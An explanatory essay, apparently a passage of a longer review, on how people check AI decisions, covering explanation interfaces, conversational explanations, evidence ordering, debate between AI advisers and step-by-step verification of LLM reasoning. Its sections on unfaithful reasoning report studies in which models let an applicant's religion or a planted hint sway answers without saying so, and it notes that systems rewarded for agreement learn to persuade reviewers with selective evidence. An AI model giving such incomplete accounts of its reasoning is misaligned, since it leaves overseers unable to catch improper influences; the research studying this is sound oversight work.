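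In the pre-trial task, the AI outscored unaided participants on familiar defendants, 68.4% to 60.9%, but the two scored about the same on unfamiliar defendants, 55.0% and 55.9%. People in this task also agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was unfamiliar. This gives some reason to send unusual cases to human reviewers, but no group significantly outperformed the AI, even with the editor.

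A pilot study with 15 people suggests one reason. Most participants either ignored the editor or played with it at length, and one said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." In the reoffending task, people who had used editable explanations were also more likely to name race and sex among the facts that influenced them most, so the editor may have strengthened existing prejudices. Participants in that task were crowd workers rather than judges, and the AI was a simple linear model. A claims handler who already suspects that renewals matter is better placed because she knows which edit to try.

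### Asking in ordinary language

A chat interface spares the reviewer from having to know the names of explanation methods. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built one that answers a typed question in these steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a small set of commands. "What would happen to patients over 30 if their body mass index rose by 10?" becomes a filter on age, a change to one column and a new prediction.
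2. The software runs those commands on the model that made the original predictions.
3. It inserts the results into a prepared sentence.

The language model only translates the user's questions into commands, so it never makes up a reason, but it can mistranslate. On three sets of test questions, the best version produced exactly the right commands 64% to 77% of the time. When it mistranslates a question, the user gets a correct answer to a different question. Each reply therefore repeats the group and the change it refers to, so that the user has a chance to notice the error.

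When a user asks which facts mattered, TalkToModel runs several explanation methods and tests each one by making small random changes to the facts it ranks highest. It then picks the method whose facts move the prediction most, since changing the facts that matter should change the prediction a lot. The chosen explanation is the best of those available, but it may still be poor.

In a trial, 45 health-care workers used both TalkToModel, a chat interface, and a conventional dashboard to answer questions about a diabetes model, such as whether it gave more weight to glucose or to age for a certain patient. They correctly answered 91.8% of the questions they completed with the chat and 66.1% of those they completed with the dashboard. When 13 participants trained in machine learning are included, the median time per question was 76 seconds with the chat and 159 seconds with the dashboard. The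 trial shows that people can get explanations more easily by chat, but it didn't test whether they catch more errors, because nobody had to decide whether the model was right about a patient.

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested chat on actual decisions. Their 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants decided alone, then saw the advice and could change their decision. One group got the advice with no explanation. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, and a third could get the same five through a scripted chat. For a fourth group, the chat also steered participants back to the facts they had said mattered most. The fifth group could type any question to an assistant based on GPT-4, which chose an explanation method and put the result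 into words.

| | Agreed with the AI | Started wrong, switched to right advice | Started right, resisted wrong advice | Final accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Chat about own reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
| GPT-4 chat | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

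The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. But all four interfaces made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct judgement when the AI was wrong, and the GPT-4 chat did this significantly more than the dashboard. Chat users spent nearly three times as long on the study as people with no explanations, and they were worse than users of the other interfaces at identifying the facts that most influenced the AI's decisions.

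He and his colleagues think the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand something better than they do. The results fit this interpretation, but the experiment did not measure the illusion directly. The percentages for resisting wrong advice are rough because the AI was wrong on only three of the ten applications. The participants were mostly lay people, and the researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study. Still, this is fairly strong evidence against assuming that a reviewer who can ask more questions will catch more errors.

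### When a language model explains itself

In both of these chat systems, software computed the explanation separately and the chat only delivered it. Many organisations now have a language model make the decision. If the claims handler asks such a model why it flagged the claim, the model usually generates more text without running a separate test of what influenced the flag.

A language model produces text one token at a time, each based on the text so far. When a reviewer asks "why?", that text already contains the claim and the flag, and the model can write a sensible justification from these alone. Training favours answers that people find correct and convincing, but such answers may not match the earlier computation. Many models write out their reasoning before they decide. This text, called a chain of thought, can affect the decision because the model takes it into account, but it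 may omit other things in the input that also affect the decision.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested for such omissions in hiring, lending and university admissions. They first had a language model suggest facts that might sway a decision, such as an applicant's religion. For each fact, they made two versions of the same application that were meant to differ in nothing else. They then gave both versions to the model under test and recorded its decisions and its reasoning. If $D^+$ is the set of applications approved only in the first version, $D^-$ the set approved only in the second, and $n$ the number of pairs, the size of the effect is

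$$\Delta=\frac{|D^+|-|D^-|}{n}.$$

A model that flips at random should flip about equally often in each direction, so a large enough imbalance means that the fact influenced the decisions. For the pairs where the decision flipped, the researchers then checked how often the reasoning cited the fact as a consideration. If it did so in no more than 30% of them, they counted the influence as unstated.

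In loan decisions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion, a net difference of about 90 approvals over 2,500 pairs. The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decisions differed. In one pair, it treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

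A reviewer who read either explanation alone would have had no reason to object, because the ratio was real and relevant. The omission is visible only when someone compares the two.

The effects were small, and the seven models in the experiment are no longer the newest. The automatic editing also produced some unlikely applicants, and an odd combination of details may itself affect a decision. The results still show that a reviewer cannot rule out an improper influence by reading the stated reasons, but they do not show that most of those reasons are false.

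Models vary widely in how often they leave out an influence on their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as a suggestion that the user preferred a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress the information, although final answers may also omit it because they are shorter. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the final answer misses useful evidence.

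Researchers are also looking inside models for signs of unfaithful reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates a model's internal activity at each token into words and trains a classifier to recognise where the written reasoning diverges from that activity. This requires access to the model's internals, which a claims handler using a commercial assistant does not have.

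### What the reviewer can still check

The claims handler can treat a verbal reason as a claim to verify, whether or not it describes how the model actually reached its decision. If the model's reason is that the policyholder raised his cover shortly before the theft, she can look up the date in the policy file. She can also ask whether that fact justifies a flag, which is how she would notice the renewal letter.

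To test whether the stated reason influenced the decision, she can remove it from the claim and run the system again, as she would for a supporting item. If the flag remains without the rise in cover, the rise was not necessary for it, although it may still have contributed. She can also change something that should make no difference, such as the customer's name, and see whether the flag disappears. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so she should also run the original claim several times to avoid mistaking a random change for the effect of her edit.

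These tests work only for the facts the reviewer thinks to change. A single claim also can't reveal an influence as small as the one Arcuschin and colleagues found for religion, which took up to 2,500 pairs of applications to establish. The insurer would have to run a test of that size on the whole system, because no reviewer could do it from her queue.

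## Which item should come next, and who should choose it?

In the opening example, the claims handler rejected a wrong flag because the second past claim on her screen happened to be one the insurer had paid. Reviewers often stop after a few items, so whoever sets the order strongly influences the verdict. The software or the reviewer can choose the order, or the interface can draw items at random.

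### How Ardent learns an order

Ardent, the system by Chan and colleagues that shows explanations for as long as the person keeps asking, learns their order from experience. It does so by estimating $q$ in the belief formula given earlier, which is how likely the person thinks an explanation would be if a given answer were right. Chan and colleagues call this number a propensity. Suppose the claims handler thinks fraud and legitimacy equally likely, then sees an explanation whose propensity is 10 for fraud and 1 for legitimacy. Her belief in fraud becomes

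$$\frac{0.5\times 10}{0.5\times 10+0.5\times 1}=\frac{10}{11}\approx 91\%.$$

The propensities are unknown, and the person is never asked how convincing she found each explanation. Ardent observes only her final action. If the propensities were known, Ardent could start with the explanation that has the highest propensity for the proposed answer.

Ardent therefore uses Thompson sampling, a common method for making good choices while still learning which ones are good. It keeps many weighted guesses about the propensities. For each new case it picks one guess at random, favouring those with more weight, and orders the explanations as if that guess were true. After the person acts, it raises the weight of the guesses under which her action was likely and lowers the weight of the others. The order varies a lot at first, because many guesses are still plausible, and settles down once a few similar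 guesses hold most of the weight.

Suppose Ardent has only two guesses, with equal weight. According to one, a similar past claim has a propensity of 10 for fraud and 1 for legitimacy. According to the other, it has no effect. An undecided claims handler sees the past claim and accepts the fraud flag. The first guess gave this outcome a probability of 10/11 and the second gave it 1/2, so the first guess now has a weight of

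$$\frac{10/11}{10/11+1/2}=\frac{20}{31}\approx 65\%.$$

If she had rejected the flag, the weight of the first guess would have fallen to about 15%. The calculation is the same whether the flag was right or wrong.

Chan and colleagues first tried Ardent in a simulated clinic. The simulated clinician is right for 90% of patients who are usually healthy, but can only guess about patients who are susceptible to a disease. The system has the opposite strengths. With randomly chosen explanations, accuracy on susceptible patients was 75%. With Ardent, accuracy started at that level and rose to 95%. But the simulation leaves out the main danger, which is that persuasion could make decisions worse. Nothing can persuade this clinician when she is already good at the decision, and the only persuasive explanation favours treatment for patients who need it.

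### Seventy difficult images

Chan and colleagues then tested Ardent on 32 volunteers from their own institution, who had to say what was in each of 70 small, blurry images. The researchers picked many images that people find hard or that neural networks often get wrong. Ardent could show five kinds of explanation. Two highlighted the parts of the image that most influenced the network, and two showed training images that the network treated as similar. The fifth covered the smallest part of the image needed to change the prediction.

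One group saw explanations in Ardent's order and another saw them in random order. A third group saw only the kind they had chosen as their favourite at the start.

| | Accuracy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72.5% (± 6.2) |
| Network alone | 50.0% |
| People with random order | 76.1% (± 3.8) |
| People with their favourite only | 75.7% (± 4.0) |
| People with Ardent | 83.4% (± 5.0) |

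Ardent's users also viewed 31.4% fewer explanations than the random-order group. Both groups viewed fewer explanations over time, and Chan and colleagues attribute the random-order group's decline to tiredness.

Ardent's users reached 83.4% accuracy, which is surprising for a system meant to maximise agreement with a network that is wrong half the time. If they had accepted every prediction, they would have scored 50%. To reach 83.4%, they must have been right about at least 67% of the images the network got wrong, even if they were right about all the others. So they often rejected wrong predictions, although the accuracy figures don't show whether Ardent helped or hindered them on those images.

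One likely reason is that participants could look back at the image. In an example from the paper, a person takes an animal for a ginger cat, the network predicts a frog, and a similar training image of a frog persuades the person that the network might be right. The person can then look at the image again with both possibilities in mind, whereas a claims handler reviewing a theft claim can't go back and look at the theft itself.

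The result is also uncertain because each group had only about eleven people. The figure for people alone pools first answers from all three groups, so part of Ardent's advantage could come from its group happening to be better at recognising images. The images were also selected for difficulty, so people and the network disagreed much more than they would in ordinary work.

### What ordering for agreement rewards

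If an insurer used Ardent's method to order past claims, the method would learn that paid claims tend to make handlers reject fraud flags, and would move those claims down the list. In the opening example, the paid claim would have come too late. The same weakness affects models trained on reviewers' approval.

An insurer that later learns the truth about some claims could reward the software for correct final verdicts instead. That would be an improvement, but if the system is right 90% of the time, most of the reward would still come from persuading handlers to accept its decisions. The insurer would have to give extra weight to the cases the system got wrong.

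*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of explanations written to persuade. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted whether a person earned more than a certain income, or whether a student would pass a course, and then explained each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants each made 20 decisions, with one style of explanation or with the prediction alone.

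Accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanation styles, or between any of them and the prediction alone. Participants followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, so an explanation doesn't need a persuasive tone to increase agreement. The persuasive style had a similar effect that fell just short of significance. The extreme style had a smaller effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

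In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones and found that much of the increase in agreement came from the wrong ones. Participants who read extremely persuasive explanations also took longer to decide and were no more accurate. Each prediction came with only one explanation, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the system could offer another argument when the first one failed.

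### How true items can mislead

A reviewer can also go wrong when every item is accurate and neutrally worded. Suppose ten past claims resemble the present one. Five of them each double the odds of fraud and the other five each halve them. Together they leave the odds unchanged:

$$2^5 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = 1.$$

The claims handler starts at even odds, and the software first shows the claims that support its flag. If she stops after four and takes each at face value, her odds are $2^4$, or 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. A fifth claim would raise them to 32 to 1. She would return to even odds only if she read all ten.

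She weighed each claim correctly, but she treated the four as a fair sample. Suppose she knew that the software had searched ten claims and put the incriminating ones first. After seeing four incriminating claims, she could then conclude only that at least four of the ten were incriminating. Suppose also that each past claim independently has a two-in-three chance of being incriminating if the present claim is fraudulent and a one-in-three chance if it is legitimate, which is why one claim doubles or halves the odds. At least four of ten claims would then be incriminating 98% of the time if the present claim is fraudulent and 44% of the time if it is legitimate, so the justified odds of fraud are about 2.2 to 1.

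Few reviewers could do this calculation, but the interface can display the totals for them. If the screen shows that five of the ten most similar claims point to fraud and five point the other way, the handler knows that the four she has read are not typical. The heartbeat interface described earlier showed such totals in a bar chart.

### Random order and the reviewer's own choice

The software could also draw the ten claims in random order. The first four would all support fraud in only one of every 42 draws. Nearly half the time, two would support each side and the handler would still be at even odds. Most of the remaining draws would leave her at 4 to 1 in one direction or the other. A random draw can still mislead her, but it is equally likely to do so for or against the flag.

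Ardent's random-order group did worse than the group that saw Ardent's order, but this has little bearing on selective evidence, because Chan and colleagues shuffled different explanations of one prediction, whereas the insurer would shuffle past claims that support different conclusions. A sensible compromise would be to find the most similar claims and show those in random order, so that the handler doesn't waste time on irrelevant ones.

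The reviewer can also choose the next item. In the Ardent study, participants who saw only their favourite kind of explanation did no better than those who saw random ones, which suggests that people don't know in advance what will help them. But the participants had to choose just once, after a single example. A claims handler who can choose each time has more useful options, such as asking for a similar claim that the insurer paid.

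### Evidence for and against each answer

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed evaluative AI, a design that gives the person this kind of control. The system rules out unlikely answers but doesn't necessarily recommend one. The person picks an answer, asks for the evidence for and against it, and can then do the same for another.

In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the lesion's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour).

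Miller objects that an ordinary explanation gives reasons only for the system's recommendation. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who reached a conclusion quickly and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. A claims handler could likewise treat the system's flag as a first idea and look for evidence against it.

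Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the design on house prices. For each fact $x_i$ about a house and each possible answer $h$, their software calculated a weight of evidence:

$$W_i(h)=\log P(x_i\mid h)-\log P(x_i\mid \text{not } h).$$

The formula compares how likely the fact is if $h$ is right with how likely it is if any other answer is right. A positive weight supports $h$ and a negative weight counts against it. A fact that doubles the odds has a weight of $\log 2$ and one that halves them has a weight of $-\log 2$, so the software can add weights where the earlier example multiplied odds.

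The 302 participants judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. They saw six facts about each house and one of three kinds of help. The model was wrong on half of the houses.

| | Overreliance | Underreliance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation with its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.290 |
| The same evidence, recommendation hidden | 54% | 41% | 0.295 |
| Evidence for and against all three answers, no recommendation | 53% | 24% | 0.267 |

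The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities people state and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. People who saw no recommendation couldn't rely on one, so for them the first two columns show how often their answer matched a wrong prediction or differed from a right one. The full evidence gave the best Brier score and took no longer than the other versions.

This is one of the better results for any design in this area, but the benefit depends on how often the model is wrong. Showing the full evidence instead of the recommendation cut overreliance by about 21 percentage points and raised underreliance by about 7. If the same rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, the switch would prevent about two wrong acceptances and cause about six wrong rejections in every 100 decisions. The two effects would balance if the model were right about 76%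 of the time. A hospital might accept that trade, because a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary second look, but an insurer with thousands of routine claims might not. Miller acknowledges that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale.

Showing both sides also fails when the model misreads the evidence. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. All the participants chose medium, but the actual price was high. The insurer's system would cause the same problem because it treats every recent rise in cover as a sign of fraud. The rise at renewal would appear as evidence for fraud and against legitimacy, whichever answer the handler selected.

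*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested a version closer to item-by-item review. Participants received 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. In the evaluative AI group, participants saw the evidence for a high income only if they clicked one button, and the evidence against it only if they clicked another. Other groups received a recommendation, all the evidence at once, both, or no help.

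The buttons did not significantly improve people's estimates, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. Kornowicz points out that in the house-price experiment some evidence was already on the screen when each question opened. Miller had foreseen that people who ignore explanations might ignore this evidence too. Each person made only four estimates, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed, but the result is a reason for caution about any design that relies on reviewers to ask for contrary evidence. Automatically showing the strongest item against the decision would be safer.

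Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment, described earlier, also gives a reason to worry about experienced reviewers. People who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, demanded less evidence in the second half of the experiment than in the first, while those who explored the evidence without a recommendation did not. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling the two kinds of puzzle apart, but they did not demand more evidence than the others.

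### One adviser or two opposed ones

Another way to show the reviewer contrary evidence is to have a second AI argue against the first. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a human judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues, who proposed this method in 2018 under the name "debate", hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. The researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy resembles item-by-item review with a system that always defends its decision, except that a real system should be wrong much less often.

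In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran an early version with people as advisers, many of them from a university debating team. The judges answered questions about short stories that only the advisers could read. Advisers could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge stated a probability for each answer and either stopped or took a small penalty to continue.

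Judges were right 84% of the time with two advisers and 74% with one. A single human adviser who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the errors with one adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was hiding it. Judges could ask for more evidence, but they didn't know what to ask for. This is an example of selective evidence, since the advisers' quotations were genuine but misled the judges by leaving out the key evidence.

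When GPT-4 replaced the advisers, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared, with 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and defending wrong answers. Michael and colleagues expected debate to become more useful as AI systems became more persuasive.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that debate had an advantage over a single adviser when GPT-4o filled the AI roles. Their 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from the AI. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The difference between the two methods was clear for judges with mainstream views but not statistically significant for the sceptics.

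The single adviser's small overall effect conceals two large ones. Combining the figures that Rahman and colleagues give for different kinds of session produces this table:

| | Judge right before | Judge right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser, arguing for the truth | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser, arguing for a falsehood | 61% | 37% |
| Two opposed advisers | 63% | 70% |

Judges who heard only from a mistaken adviser did much worse than they had alone. Single advisers also raised judges' confidence in wrong answers. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after hearing advice, confidence rose about twice as much with one adviser as with two.

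These rates also explain why an organisation that looks only at overall accuracy might still prefer one adviser. If a system argues for its own decision and is right 90% of the time, the rates in the table imply that judges would be right about 79% of the time, compared with 70% for debate. But when the system was wrong, judges would be right only 37% of the time with one adviser, compared with about 70% with two. Judges might behave differently with a more reliable adviser, so these numbers are only a guide.

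Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge saw only one exchange, so judges could not learn from earlier ones how the advisers behaved.

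Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser did not improve it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and the final nine-point gap between the groups is uncertain because the 507 participants were split across five conditions. Still, in both this experiment and the one on COVID-19 claims, a single adviser who was wrong half the time gave no overall benefit, while two opposed advisers gave a moderate one.

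Carro and colleagues also tried AI models as judges, which would save the cost of human reviewers. Debate significantly improved GPT-5.2's accuracy, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was just short of statistically significant. Three small open models also did worse after debate, one of them significantly.

Debate is hard to use in claims handling because somebody has to pay for a second argument on every case, even the many straightforward ones. It also needs judges who hear both sides out. Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the errors judges made with two human advisers, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing her mind, before anyone could answer the argument that had convinced her. They suggest requiring another round in both situations. An item-by-item interface could do the same by showing one more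 item, preferably one that points the other way, whenever a reviewer tries to finish after the first item or immediately after changing her verdict.

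## Does showing one step at a time help reviewers find errors?

The steps of a written solution depend on one another, unlike similar past claims, which a claims handler can read in any order because each is a separate piece of evidence. An early mistake in a solution can therefore make the conclusion wrong even if every later step is sound. Showing the steps one at a time could help a reviewer examine each of them properly, but it could also hide how they fit together.

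### School mathematics in four formats

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked 125 undergraduates to check solutions to school mathematics problems. One problem was to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom floor 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 tiles long. The floor is 60 inches (5 feet) by 120 inches (10 feet), so its area is 50 square feet. A faulty solution might convert the 60-inch width to 6 feet, then multiply correctly and get 60 square feet.

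Each participant checked ten solutions of four to seven steps. Nine contained a different kind of planted error each, such as a calculation mistake, a wrong unit conversion, a missing step or a step that contradicts another. The tenth was correct. Participants marked each solution correct or incorrect, and had to identify the faulty step in any they marked incorrect. They had no time limit, but could not change an answer after submitting it.

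Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats:

- Plain text showed the whole solution at once.
- Stepped text showed one step at a time, with buttons to move forward and back.
- Pseudo-code turned each step into a line resembling a computer program. The buttons ran through the lines as a programmer would when looking for a bug, while a panel tracked the value of each quantity.
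- The graph drew quantities as nodes and joined them with the operations that connect them. Its buttons also moved through the solution one step at a time.

| | Correct verdicts | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Stepped text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

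Reviewers did significantly better with all three interactive formats than with plain text, on both verdicts and faulty steps, although the verdict result for stepped text was only just significant (p = 0.047). The three formats did not differ significantly in verdicts, and none was significantly faster than plain text. The paper gives the same overall test result for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is almost certainly a copying mistake. The comparisons between individual formats have their own figures, so they may be unaffected.

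### Why the buttons may not be the reason

Unlike plain text, the interactive formats also kept the problem on screen beside the solution, listed the problem's key numbers in a short summary, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared. A participant could check a number in the solution against the summary without rereading the problem, which might be enough to explain the improvement.

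The pseudo-code result also suggests that showing one step at a time was not essential. Pseudo-code was the only interactive format that did not reveal its steps one at a time, yet its users did about as well as those with stepped text. Zhou and colleagues did not isolate the effect of stepping, which would require giving everyone the summary and colours, then showing half of them the whole solution at once and the other half one step at a time.

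### Nine wrong solutions out of ten

Nine of the ten solutions each participant saw were wrong, so someone who marked every solution incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that matching the nine wrong solutions with nine right ones would have meant 18 questions per person, which they thought would be too tiring. They could instead have shown each person five right and five wrong solutions and divided the nine kinds of error among the participants.

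The imbalance matters because a format that only made reviewers more suspicious would have looked like an improvement. Suppose a new screen makes reviewers reject an extra 10 percentage points of both right and wrong solutions. Accuracy rises by 8 points if nine in ten solutions are wrong, but falls by 8 points if one in ten is wrong, which is closer to what most reviewers see in their work.

The accuracy figures also leave the detection rate uncertain. The plain-text group caught between 70.6% of the wrong solutions, if everyone recognised the one right solution, and 81.7%, if nobody did. The same calculation gives 78.4% to 89.6% for stepped text and 84.0% to 95.1% for the graph. Only the graph's range is entirely above the range for plain text.

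How often people found the faulty step is better evidence, because a reviewer can suspect an error without knowing which step is wrong. However, people who have already found several errors probably search harder for the next one than reviewers who seldom see an error. In the Anthropic study described earlier, each session had only one dangerous command, and most testers failed to block it. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but Zhou's detection rates are probably much higher than a reviewer would achieve on a system that is usually right.

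### When checking is worth the effort

By 2023, many experiments had found that explanations failed to reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed cognitive biases or misplaced trust. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the likely benefit. If so, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving the task alone.

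Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this account in words, but a simple version of it says that a person checks when

$$(1-p)\,d\,L > c.$$

As before, $p$ is the share of decisions the system gets right. Here $d$ is the chance that checking would expose a wrong decision, $L$ is what the person loses by accepting one, and $c$ is the effort of checking, either by solving the task herself or by following the explanation, whichever is easier.

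Five studies with 731 people in total tested the account using mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the correct one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

On small mazes (10 by 10 squares) and medium ones (25 by 25), the highlighted path did not reduce overreliance. People could find their own way out of a small maze about as easily as they could follow the path. On large mazes (50 by 50), where solving one alone took much more effort, the path reduced overreliance, as the account predicts.

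The format of the explanation mattered too. Some participants got the path as written directions ("left, left, up, right") instead of a highlighted line. The directions contained the same information, but participants had to trace them through the maze square by square. Overreliance was higher with written directions than with highlighting on both medium and large mazes, and no lower than with the AI's answer alone. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, similarly reports that written reasons increased overreliance, while highlighting within the text had no significant effect.

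In an exploratory study, Vasconcelos and colleagues turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. The result shows that people reject a wrong answer when the error is obvious, but few real systems could use this design because the software has to detect the error first. Software can easily detect that a path crosses a wall, but if the insurer's software could detect that its own reasoning about a claim was wrong, it could correct the decision without a reviewer.

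Another study varied the benefit of checking the AI by paying participants either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze. Participants overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was larger. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, checking raises expected pay by at most 0.2 cents per maze at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one.

The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between a maze with only the AI's answer, for 100 credits, and one that also had an explanation, for fewer. After each choice, the software adjusted the smaller payment to find the amount at which the two options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones. They also gave up about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

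These were low-stakes puzzles, and every explanation was designed to reveal the AI's mistakes, which many real explanations cannot do. For example, a claims handler can understand every detail of a similar past claim and still not know whether the present one is fraudulent. A mathematics solution is more like the maze, because a reviewer can check each step herself.

On this account, stepping should help only when it makes a mistake easier to see. If the buttons just divide the same text into smaller pieces, the reviewer has as much to check as before and must click as well. The account also suggests that Zhou's participants may have been unusually careful because nine in ten of the solutions they reviewed were wrong, so checking was almost always worthwhile. When a system is wrong only 2% of the time, the expected benefit of checking is a tenth of what it is at 20%, unless the errors are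 more serious.

### Graphs with the same content as the text

Zhou's graph did best, but it also had the summary and colours. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared graphs and text more fairly. A language model set out its reasoning as an argument map, which links premises and intermediate conclusions to a final conclusion and marks each link as support or objection. From this map, the software produced both a graph and a text with headings and bullet points. The graph showed each statement as a short phrase. Participants could open or close its branches and hover over a phrase to read the full statement.

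The 204 participants each answered 15 questions, then saw the model's reasoning for each and could change their answer. On five questions, the reasoning supported a wrong answer. Some participants had verbal puzzles, such as using a list of a person's timed activities to work out when they could have visited a park. Others had visual puzzles that involved finding the missing picture in a pattern.

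On verbal puzzles, the graph reduced overreliance by 14 percentage points compared with the text. It also raised by 13 points the share of wrong answers that participants corrected. On hard questions, these improvements were 20 and 18 points, while easy questions showed no benefit. This fits the cost-benefit account, since an explanation can save more work on a hard question.

On visual puzzles, the graph made participants worse at checking answers. They rejected right answers 19 percentage points more often than people who read the text, and replaced wrong answers with right ones 23 points less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that checking was harder because participants had to translate what they saw in the picture into the graph's abstract statements while keeping the picture in mind, but they did not test this explanation directly.

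Participants preferred the format that helped them less on both kinds of puzzle. They found the text more satisfying on verbal puzzles and the graph more satisfying on visual ones, where they also spent less time on each question with the graph (28.2 seconds, against 36.7 with the text). Zhou's participants rated the graph the most satisfying, which matched their results, but an organisation that chose its review screen by asking reviewers what they liked could easily choose the wrong one.

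The experiment tested how the reasons were laid out. Participants could see the outline of the argument and open its details as needed, so the results don't show whether they would have done better or worse with only one step on the screen at a time. On verbal puzzles, the graph reduced overreliance more among people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, but it also increased their underreliance more.

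### What a single step can hide

A reviewer who sees only the step that converts 60 inches to 6 feet can recognise the error immediately. She can find other errors only by comparing steps. For example, if one step gives the length as 10 feet and a later one uses 12, each may look reasonable alone. A missing step is even harder to notice because it never appears on the screen. She can use the buttons to go back, but she first has to suspect that something is wrong.

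Zhou and colleagues planted both contradictory and missing steps, so their experiment could in principle have shown whether showing one step at a time hides such errors. They found no significant difference between formats for any single kind of error. But each participant saw only one example of each kind, so there were only roughly 30 verdicts per format for each kind. They could easily have failed to detect a moderate disadvantage for stepped text on missing steps.

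The solutions were also short. A reviewer can remember most of what she has read after seven steps, but an agent's trace may be far longer. Many reviewers don't see the steps at all. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), which presents a tool for finding errors in a model's reasoning, notes that mainstream products such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate steps, so most users have no established way to check them.

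### Starting with an overview

A reviewer could instead see an outline first and open individual items from there. Lee, Lam and colleagues built such a system for food scientists (*VArify*, 2026). It answers questions using FoodAtlas, a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers.

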